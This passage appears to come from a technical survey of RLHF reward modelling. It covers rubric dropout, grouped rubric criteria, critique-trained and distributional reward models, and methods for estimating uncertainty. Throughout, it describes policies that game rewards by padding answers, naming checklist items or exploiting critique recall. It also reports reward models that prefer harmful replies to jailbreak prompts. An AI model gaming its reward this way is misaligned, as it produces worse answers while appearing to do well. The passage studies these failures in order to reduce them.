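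Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways, so if dropout removes only some of the overlapping criteria, the rest still reward the same trick. With three overlapping criteria, independent dropout at 50% removes all of them in only one step out of eight. Block Dropout, a variant, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which removes them together in about half the steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

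Nearly all these figures come from single runs. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, twice with each method. It scored 23.1 and 26.2 with ordinary dropout and 25.9 and 25.1 with Block Dropout, so either method can look better depending on which runs one compares. A 2-point gain in medicine could easily be chance, but the 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

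Dropout also cannot make up for criteria missing from a rubric. If no criterion penalises false claims, a policy can still gain reward through confident padding. Dropout does not eliminate the judge's errors either. In medicine, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the gold judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on the weighted sum, under which a clinical answer that fails to send the patient to hospital can win back the lost points with reminders to rest and drink water. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it:

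$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the group. Suppose the Everest rubric puts the temperature, the reason and the absence of false claims in one group and the practical consequence in another. The terse answer still scores 0.90, but the friendly one drops from 0.69 to 0.3/2.9 = 0.10.

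Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into groups and rewrites each group as a single description. It also adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something like delay urgent care, whatever else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

The team could see the difference between the rewards before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100.

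| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score much higher after losing its most important sentence and gaining a medical term. A developer could run this check on any rubric with little effort.

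The paper's training experiments report two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician criteria about whether the answer gets the decision right for the user. A DeepSeek model judged both. The following results are for Qwen3-4B in medicine, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
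|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half, and shorter answers barely helped. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss, so how a reward combines its criteria matters. This finding adds to Mahmoud's explanation more than it replaces it, because most of the loss remains even with ProRubric, and missing criteria could explain part of what remains.

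The fifth row weakens the case for ProRubric in particular. Giving the judge the whole list, as Gunjal's team had done a year earlier, worked just as well in medicine and needs no grouping. ProRubric has a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for either whole-list ratings or plain grouping. Putting everything into a single ProRubric group also matched the full method's appropriateness in medicine, but about two thirds of the GRPO groups then had identical rewards, which gave the policy no training signal.

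A policy trained with ProRubric still scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds its groups together, so extra material raises the reward whenever it completes another group, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Two judges working without a rubric disagreed about whether the trained policy was better than the untrained model. Training the model to imitate the responses supplied with the rubric dataset reached 66.3 on appropriateness with similar coverage, though imitation training also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points.

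### Reward models trained on human critiques

Annotators can also explain their preferences in their own words, without a list of criteria. A reward model that writes a critique before choosing might reject the friendly Everest answer for being too chatty or for the pasta error. Training on the choice alone rewards both critiques equally. Wang and colleagues used human critiques from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset to distinguish between such critiques.

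They trained the reward model itself with GRPO. It gets −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for the wrong choice, 1 for the right choice, and a bonus of up to 1 if the critique also agrees with the human one. To measure agreement, GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from both critiques, leaving out minor complaints, and matches them. With precision $P$, the share of the model's points that the human also made, and recall $R$, the share of the human's points that the model found, the score is

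$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and the critique earns the bonus if this exceeds 0.5. Suppose the human objected to the pasta claim and the padding. A critique that makes three points, one of which is the pasta claim, has $P = 1/3$, $R = 1/2$ and a score of 0.4, so it gets no bonus. If two of its three points match, the score is 0.8. The team avoided using recall alone because it tended to cause reward hacking, which makes sense, since a critique could then list every conceivable fault at no cost.

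A language model judged critiques much more reliably when it compared them with a human-written critique than when it was simply asked whether they were sound. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time with the comparison and 49% without it. With so few examples, the 86% could easily be off by 10 points.

Human critiques are scarce, so the team trained a second network to predict the reward, including the bonus, for data that had only choices. They kept updating this network on the human critiques as the reward model changed. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed was simpler but did worse than ignoring critiques altogether, probably because it made the rewards inconsistent.

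With a 7-billion-parameter model, the critique bonus raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 54.4% to 57.6% and the average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the last figure as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) The gain in the average is modest, and the result is still below those of three 8-billion-parameter scalar reward models, which averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%.

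The bonus made more difference in policy training. Across four judges, the policy trained against the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons with the policy trained against a choice-only version and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter.

Scoring the critiques and updating the second network lengthened each step of reward model training by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for the larger one, with as much as possible running in parallel. The finished model also takes more compute to use than a scalar model, because it writes a critique for every comparison, while a scalar model needs one pass per response. It compares only two responses at a time, so producing the individual scores that GRPO needs required a double-elimination tournament among each prompt's responses.

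## Modelling reward as a distribution

A written critique records why one annotator preferred a response, but not whether other people would have agreed. Distributional reward models predict a distribution over possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. The distribution is meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread in the judgments. How well it does this depends mostly on the training labels.

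### Hidden context and the Borda count

When a dataset mixes the judgments of people who want different things, scalar training still produces one ranking. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell work out which one in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred:

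$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judgments that favour $a$ over $b$. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero shows that the win rates the model predicts for a response have the same sum as its observed win rates, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a network that can fit any set of scores.

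The paper's example is a college admissions assistant trained on feedback from students. Suppose 20% of them have low incomes and gain 10 units of value from information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme, while the other 80% lose 1 unit because they have to read past it. The expected value of including the information is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2$. But only 20% of students choose the answer that includes it, so the learned reward difference is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = \ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$, and policy training discourages the information. The difference would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units.

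Expected value lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, so it isn't always the better rule. The two rules give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, but they can disagree when it affects some responses more than others, as it does here.

The proof by Siththaranjan et al. includes a stranger case, in which the majority preference and the expected value give the same ranking but the learned reward gives a different one. In the next table, the 10% of users who value Q at 1 are among the 40% who value P at 0.

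| Response | Value to users | Average value | Average chance of beating the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% |
| Q | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| R | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Suppose 60% of users prefer response P to response Q. Q still gets the highest reward, because it beats another response, R, more often than P does. Without R in the dataset, P would rank first. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

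Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, a weakness long known from elections. Suppose that five of 11 annotators prefer X to Y, six prefer Y to X, and all of them put Z last. When each response is compared with the other two, X wins 16 of 22 judgments and Y wins 17, so Y ranks first. If two of X's supporters falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's total falls to 15 and X ranks first. To do this, annotators would have to know which responses are close rivals. Paid contractors who see a few random pairs are unlikely to know this, but an organised group of users who rate a chatbot's answers more plausibly could.

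### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning (DPL) keeps the ordinary comparison data but changes what the reward model outputs. In the mean-and-variance form, the network gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe a normal distribution of the values that different people or criteria might assign to it. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference of the means and its variance is the sum of the variances, so the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

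$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The loss for a comparison is $-\log P(a \succ b)$ when $a$ is the chosen response.

The categorical form represents a response's reward as a probability distribution over ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is the total probability of all combinations in which $a$ has the higher value, plus half the probability of a tie. This form can represent a response that half of people love and half hate, because it can have a peak at each end, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak, in the middle.

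Both forms provide a test for hidden context across a whole dataset, based on the share of variance that the text of the responses explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}.$$

If the means have a variance of 3 and the average variance within a response is 1, $r^2$ is 0.75. The remaining quarter of the variance comes from something that isn't in the reward model's input.

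The spread of each response's reward distribution allows risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by a low quantile instead of the mean. A draw from the distribution falls below the 0.01 quantile 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this quantile equals $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose the friendly Everest answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the terse one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 0.01 quantile is −0.33 for the friendly answer and −0.16 for the terse one, so risk-averse scoring picks the terse answer despite its lower mean.

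### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Training one reward model on both sets without specifying the criterion creates hidden context. In the original data, however, the prompts revealed the criterion, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

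They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each criterion separately and on the mixture. With the mean-and-variance form, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the mixture. With the categorical form, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms detected the mixture without any input indicating that the data was mixed. But they gave very different values for the same data, so an $r^2$ of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, and a developer can only compare datasets by using the same form for each.

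The next table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one, on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safety training. The last column gives each model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
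| Scalar, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring by a low quantile of the learned distribution reduced the vulnerability, while scoring by the mean made it slightly worse than with the scalar model. A harmful but informative response scores well on one criterion and badly on the other, so its distribution is wide and its low quantile is poor. The categorical model's drop to 13.4% is fairly convincing, at about 25 pairs compared with 47 for the scalar model. The mean-and-variance model's 20.3% is only nine pairs better than the scalar result. Both risk-averse models also lost about 2 points of helpfulness accuracy relative to the scalar model.

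A developer who knows which criterion annotators used for each label could train two reward models and combine them, as Safe RLHF does. DPL is for datasets where nobody recorded the criterion, or where annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

### What comparisons can and cannot identify

A difference in means of 1 with a total variance of 1 gives $\Phi(1/1) = 84\%$. A difference of 2 with a total variance of 4 gives $\Phi(2/2)$, also 84%. A comparison therefore can't show whether two responses are close in value and people mostly agree, or far apart and people disagree a lot. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation for a prompt by the same positive number leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

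Collecting more responses per prompt can reveal which of them are relatively divisive. With $n$ responses, there are $2n-2$ unknowns after fixing an arbitrary zero and scale, and $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. At least four responses are needed for there to be as many pairs as unknowns, and each pair would need many judgments to estimate its win rate. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt and one label for the pair, so the variances a reward model learns from them come from patterns across prompts and from the design of the network.

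This problem only partly affects risk-averse scoring. Rescaling a prompt's distributions, or shifting them all by the same amount, doesn't change which response has the highest low quantile. But rescaling can change whether one prompt looks more divisive than another, so a rule such as "send every response with a variance above 2 to a human" has little basis in the comparisons.

Assuming that utilities are independent causes a different error. The same person usually judges both responses, and a taste that raises the value of one may also raise the value of the other. Suppose half of users like chatty answers and value two of them at 3 and 3.5, while the other half dislike chatty answers and value the same two at −3 and −2.5. Everyone prefers the second answer. The means are 0 and 0.5 and each variance is 9, so the formula predicts that only $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{18}) = 55\%$ will choose it. Training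 has to shrink the variances to fit the unanimous choices, which removes the disagreement about chattiness from the model.

A correct formula would subtract twice the covariance from the sum of the variances. Comparisons only provide information about the spread of the difference, so they can't determine the covariance separately. Disagreement that affects both responses equally doesn't change the comparison data.

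The Gaussian form also fits the Pell Grant example poorly. If an answer without the information has a fixed value of 0, an answer with it has a mean value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal distribution with those values predicts that 61% of students will want the information, but in the data 20% do. To fit the data, training must therefore give the answer with the information a negative mean, just as the scalar model does. The categorical form could represent the two groups, but the comparisons still don't show whether the minority gains 10 or 1,000.

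Siththaranjan's team prove that no method can always recover the order of options' expected values from comparisons with hidden context. In one of their two cases, half of people value an option at 3 and half at −1, so its average value is 1. In the other, the values are 1 and −3, so the average is −1. The comparisons are the same in both cases, because half of people prefer the option to one worth 0. A developer who needs to know how strongly people feel therefore has to collect more than their choices between options.

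### Quantiles fitted to ratings

Ratings have a fixed scale, so a model trained on them can learn a spread with a definite size. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, does this by predicting 19 quantiles of each attribute's rating, from 0.05 to 0.95. To train the prediction $q$ for quantile $\tau$ on a rating $s$, he uses the pinball loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau\,(s-q) & \text{if } s \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-s) & \text{if } s < q.\end{cases}$$

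At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss penalizes predicting too high nine times as much per point as predicting too low, so the best prediction is the value with about 10% of ratings below it. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss penalizes both errors equally, so the best prediction is the median.

In the HelpSteer2 example, the friendly Everest answer received five helpfulness ratings, three 4s and two 1s. For quantile $\tau$, predicting 1 gives a total loss of $9\tau$ and predicting 4 gives $6(1-\tau)$, so the better prediction is 1 for quantiles below 0.4 and 4 for quantiles above it. The quantiles therefore recover both groups of ratings and their sizes, while a regression model would predict the average of 2.8, which no annotator gave.

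Dorka's reward model, QRM, otherwise follows ArmoRM, including its frozen network and gating weights. For each quantile, it takes the weighted average of the attributes' predictions. The result is not a mixture distribution, although the paper calls it one. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, averaging the quantiles with equal weights puts all the probability at 0.5, whereas a mixture would put half at 0 and half at 1. QRM's final distribution can therefore hide the kind of conflict between attributes that DPL detected in Anthropic's data.

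QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench and ArmoRM scored 90.8. The gap is smaller than the benchmark's standard error, so it only weakly supports Dorka's suggestion that distributions handle conflicting labels better. He also points out that a benchmark based on one number per response doesn't test the main advantage of distributions.

Dorka used the full distribution in policy training by replacing the mean reward with the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which penalises low rewards more than it credits high ones. With $\lambda = 1$, a guaranteed reward of 2 scores −0.14, while an even chance of 0 or 4, which has the same mean, scores −0.51. A policy trained this way ended with higher values in the lowest quantiles than one trained on the mean, and with a similar average reward. QRM produced both these measurements and the training signal, so the results show that the policy learned to satisfy the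 new reward, but not that people would find fewer of its responses bad.

Datasets of this kind usually publish one aggregated label per response, and Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work. With only one label per response, the spread of the quantiles comes from differences between responses that the frozen network represents similarly. Some of those differences may reflect disagreement between annotators, but others are real differences in quality that a better network could detect.

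### URM's Gaussian attribute head

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, predict a mean and a standard deviation for each of HelpSteer2's five attributes. Their model, URM, has 8 billion parameters, and they compared two ways to train it. The first is maximum likelihood, which for one rating $s$ minimises

$$\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma.$$

The loss penalizes errors more heavily when $\sigma$ is small, and it also penalizes a large $\sigma$ directly. It is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the typical size of the error, so the model assigns a wide distribution to responses whose ratings are hard to predict.

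The second method draws a random score from the predicted distribution and applies the ordinary squared error to it. On average, this loss is $(s-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, which always falls as $\sigma$ shrinks. Lou's team derive this and report that $\sigma$ dropped to around 0.01 in practice. The next table gives RewardBench scores for both methods, starting from two existing reward models.

| Training | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | FsfairX, Llama 3 8B |
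|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| One number per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Gaussian, squared error on samples | 92.9 | 89.9 |

The squared-error version scored best even though its distribution has almost no spread, while the maximum-likelihood version, which models the spread properly, did worse than a model with no distribution. The high scores are therefore poor evidence that modelling preferences as distributions improves accuracy. Lou and colleagues suggest that random sampling during training makes the model more robust, which is plausible. They also averaged the weights of two training runs for the squared-error version but not for the maximum-likelihood one, which may explain part of the gap. The Skywork-based version used a gating network whose training data overlapped with RewardBench. Without that network, its four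 category scores average 92.6, about the same as before training.

The team used the maximum-likelihood version to measure uncertainty. They added up the variances of the five attributes, treating the attributes as independent. This understates the total variance if an annotator's error in one rating carries over into another, as probably happened with correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

The ensemble, URME, consists of three URMs trained with different random seeds. It measures uncertainty by the largest gap between the three rewards or by the largest variance any model predicts. The gap is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, since models fitted to the same labels should differ most where those labels provide little guidance. Both measures were much higher on multiplication questions, which stood in for unfamiliar prompts, than on examples from the training data. But the appendix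 lists only three examples of each kind, and the training examples had consistent ratings. A fairer test would compare unfamiliar prompts with familiar kinds of prompts that the models had not been trained on.

More useful evidence comes from about 2,000 held-out prompts, where accuracy improved when the team discarded the most uncertain rewards. Penalising uncertain responses during PPO also raised the policy's win rate against its starting model above the 60.2% it reached without the penalty.

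### MaxMin-RLHF: a reward model for each group

A single distribution shows that people disagree about a response but not whether the same people disagree about the next one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the population consists of several groups and learns a separate reward model for each. It fits these models by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group produced each set of judgments and refitting each group's model to the judgments assigned to it.

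MaxMin-RLHF first proves a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a group. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the feedback and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. For two equally distinctive groups that supply 80% and 20% of the feedback, the bound is four times as high for the smaller one. The paper calls this an impossibility result. But no single policy can be ideal for groups that want opposite things, however many reward models the developer trains. MaxMin-RLHF also ends with a single policy, so it changes the compromise between the groups rather than removing the need for one.

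The policy maximises the reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In an experiment with film reviews, a majority preferred positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority preferred concise text and didn't care about sentiment. A policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the max-min objective did better than existing methods with GPT-2 and with the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. The film-review experiment favours the method, because a review can easily be both positive and short.

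In the Pell Grant example, the max-min rule would leave the information out, because including it gives the high-income group −1 and omitting it gives both groups 0. The same rule favours including the information if each group's reward is measured relative to its favourite option. Omitting it then leaves the low-income group 10 below its favourite, while including it leaves the high-income group only 1 below. Bradley-Terry training does not fix the zero point of the reward for any prompt, so the developer has to choose one, and that choice may determine which group benefits.

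*MPO* (2025), a paper on combining policies after training, also says MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations. One difficulty is that a reward model for each group doesn't show which group a new user belongs to.

### PRISM: experts chosen by the prompt

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses several reward models, with weights that depend on the prompt. It adds eight small output heads, called experts, to a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. Each expert predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every response. Training has two stages.

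In the first, all eight experts learn from the same comparisons without labels for groups or attributes. Expert $k$ predicts that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected one $y_r$ with probability

$$P_k \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y_c)-\mu_k(y_r)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(\sigma_k^2(y_c)+\sigma_k^2(y_r)\big)}}\right),$$

where the $\sigma$ outside the brackets is the sigmoid function. This is a standard approximation to the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the two normal distributions. A difference in means of 2 gives 88% if the total variance is zero and 71% if it is 10. A larger variance also weakens the gradient on the means. An expert that keeps getting some pairs wrong can therefore reduce its loss by raising its variance there, while another expert specialises in them. As in DPL, a wider gap can offset a larger variance, a trade-off that PURM, another model that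 learns distributions from comparisons, also faces.

In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and a router learns to set their weights from the prompt and, where available, the judging criterion. The predicted probability averages over every combination of one expert for the first response and one for the second, including combinations where a humour expert scores one response and a safety expert scores the other. Their scores are hard to compare because the first stage trains only the differences between scores from the same expert and does not fix each expert's zero point.

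Zhou's team tested PRISM on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a synthetic dataset in which every preference reverses under a different criterion. MiCRo, an earlier mixture model, was trained on the same data. The fixed mixture uses the same kind of reward model as MaxMin-RLHF.

| Reward model, 3B | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 76.3 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 68.6 |
| Fixed mixture | 76.0 | 78.4 | – | – |
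| MiCRo | 78.3 | 82.2 | 90.2 | 70.8 |
| PRISM | 79.1 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 72.9 |

The 17-point gain over the scalar model on RPR comes mostly from using the criterion, since a model that doesn't use it can't predict a preference that the criterion reverses. MiCRo also used the criterion and came within about a point of PRISM on the first two datasets. The fixed mixture scores well on RPR here, but with an 8-billion-parameter base it scored 60.6%, below the scalar model's 62.2%.

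The experts specialised. On RPR, they split into two groups with strongly opposed rankings. Some were most accurate on humour and storytelling and others on factual accuracy, and the router usually gave weight to the matching experts. Zhou and colleagues named the experts' roles after looking at these results, so the names are interpretations.

They describe an expert's variance as epistemic uncertainty and report that it was 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2. But their derivation suggests that the variance is partly aleatoric, because it rises when a label contradicts the expert's prediction. On a divisive pair, some labels will keep contradicting the prediction however much data the developer collects.

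The team also trained three policies with GRPO. With the scalar reward, the policy's win rate rose early and then collapsed, but with PRISM's full distribution it stayed high. On Arena-Hard 2.0, a separate benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.6 with the full distribution, 6.2 with the experts' weighted means and 4.1 with the scalar reward. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 20.2, 19.2 and 19.1. The full version also compared each response with a stored baseline answer and capped large rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation reduced reward hacking using similar steps but no distribution, so the variances may explain only part of the improvement. The printed reward formula can't be exactly what the team used, because it squares the difference from the baseline and would reward a response for being much worse than the baseline.

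### Values, ambiguity or error?

A wide distribution is only useful if the developer knows why people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in two datasets with several human judgments per pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, the team restored the annotations that NVIDIA had filtered out for high disagreement. Leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

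Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
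| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Refusals were another cause, mostly in MultiPref. On these figures, most of the spread comes from differences in taste and unclear requests, and deep conflicts of values are rarer. But the sample is small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. The researchers also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6).

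These disagreements barely affect the confidence of ordinary reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, once with the majority's choice and once with every annotator's label. Using every label lowered the average from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. This made the model less confident overall, but it was still nearly as confident on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed.

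Training a distributional model on all the individual labels worked better, raising the AUROC for separating divisive from agreed pairs by 0.16. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one, and guessing gives 0.5. Having several labels per response makes this possible because they show disagreement about the same text directly, whereas QRM and URM estimate it from different texts with one label each.

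Even an accurate spread doesn't show what caused it, and developers should respond differently to each cause. If a prompt is ambiguous, the policy should ask what the user meant or cover both readings. If people differ over length, it should follow the user's preference where it can. Risk-averse scoring treats the spread as a risk in both cases and favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, which could make answers bland. Risk-averse scoring is most useful for errors that only some annotators notice. For the friendly Everest answer, a low quantile would reflect the judgement of the two annotators who noticed the false claim about pasta.

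## Estimating what the reward model does not know

Many settings of a reward model's parameters fit the same comparisons about equally well but may score a new response very differently. Ordinary training returns only one of them. To estimate the resulting epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, researchers produce several plausible reward models, or describe the plausible ones mathematically, and measure how much their scores differ.

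### Ensembles of models, adapters and heads

An ensemble is a set of $K$ reward models, called members, trained on the same task with some randomness between them. For a response with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the reward is their mean and the uncertainty $u$ is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

$u$ is roughly how far a typical member's score lies from the average. Suppose five members score the friendly Everest answer 2.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 1.6. The mean is 2.0 and $u$ is 0.35. For the same answer in a language missing from the training data, they might give 4.1, 0.2, 2.0, 3.5 and 0.2. These scores have the same mean, but $u$ is 1.8.

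The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train every member as a complete network. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one pretrained language model for each member, gave each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuned all its parameters. They also trained each member on a different random half of the comparisons, counting each one twice. An ensemble of ten such models takes about ten times as much computation to train and use as a single model, and ten times the storage.

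Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer resources to train and store. It keeps the original network fixed and adds a small trainable correction to its weight matrices. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Each ensemble member is a set of corrections with its own output layer. But the corrections change the network's internal states, so scoring a response still takes one pass through the network per member.

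Small heads avoid the repeated passes. The frozen language model turns each response into a list of features $z$ once, and each head is a small network that turns $z$ into a reward. The training loss pulls each head toward its own random starting point, so where the comparisons provide little guidance, the heads stay different and their scores spread out. However, the heads can differ only in how they use the features, so none of them can penalise the pasta claim if $z$ doesn't record that it is false.

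### Dropout at test time

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use it during training to prevent overfitting. If it is left on afterwards, the model gives a slightly different score on each pass, and the spread of those scores serves as $u$. A single trained model can therefore be used instead of an ensemble.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, applied this to existing reward models, switching off 2% of units and scoring each response four times. They used the spread of the four scores to decide which responses had rewards close enough to count as ties. Their GRPO training runs took only about 15% longer, because scoring is a small part of the work. To their surprise, more than four passes did not improve their results. For normally distributed scores, a standard deviation estimated from four values is typically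 off by about 40%, so their method seems to need only a rough estimate of the spread.

The theory behind test-time dropout assumes that the network was also trained with dropout. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that reward models usually aren't, so the spread of their scores is not an exact estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It partly reflects how much dropping units disrupts a network that wasn't trained for it.

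### A Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian method calculates the spread without sampling any models. It uses a linear head on frozen features $z$, so the reward is $\theta^\top z$. Before training, it assumes that the weights $\theta$ follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Training finds the most probable weights given the comparisons. The Laplace approximation then uses a normal distribution centered on those weights to describe which other weights are plausible. This distribution is wider in directions where the loss rises more slowly.

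The matrix $H$ records that steepness. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, with $z_c$ and $z_r$ for the features of the chosen and rejected responses,

$$H = \lambda I + \sum (z_c - z_r)(z_c-z_r)^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

The sum runs over all training comparisons, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the starting assumption. $H$ adds up how much the two responses in each comparison differed along each direction in feature space. Its inverse is small for directions well covered by the comparisons and large for the others. Therefore $z^\top H^{-1} z$ is large when the response's features lie in poorly covered directions, and the square root converts it to the units of the reward.

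Suppose there are two features and $\lambda = 1$. In 99 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second. $H$ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Three more comparisons, in which the responses differ by 1 on the second feature only, would reduce the uncertainty of the (0, 1) response to 0.5.

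The full Laplace formula weights each comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its predicted probability. The weight is at most 0.25, when the two responses are evenly matched, and close to zero when one is the obvious winner. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out, as some earlier work did, because they change whenever the head is updated. Every comparison then counts at least four times as much, so where the data outweigh the starting assumption, the estimated uncertainty is at most half what the full formula gives.

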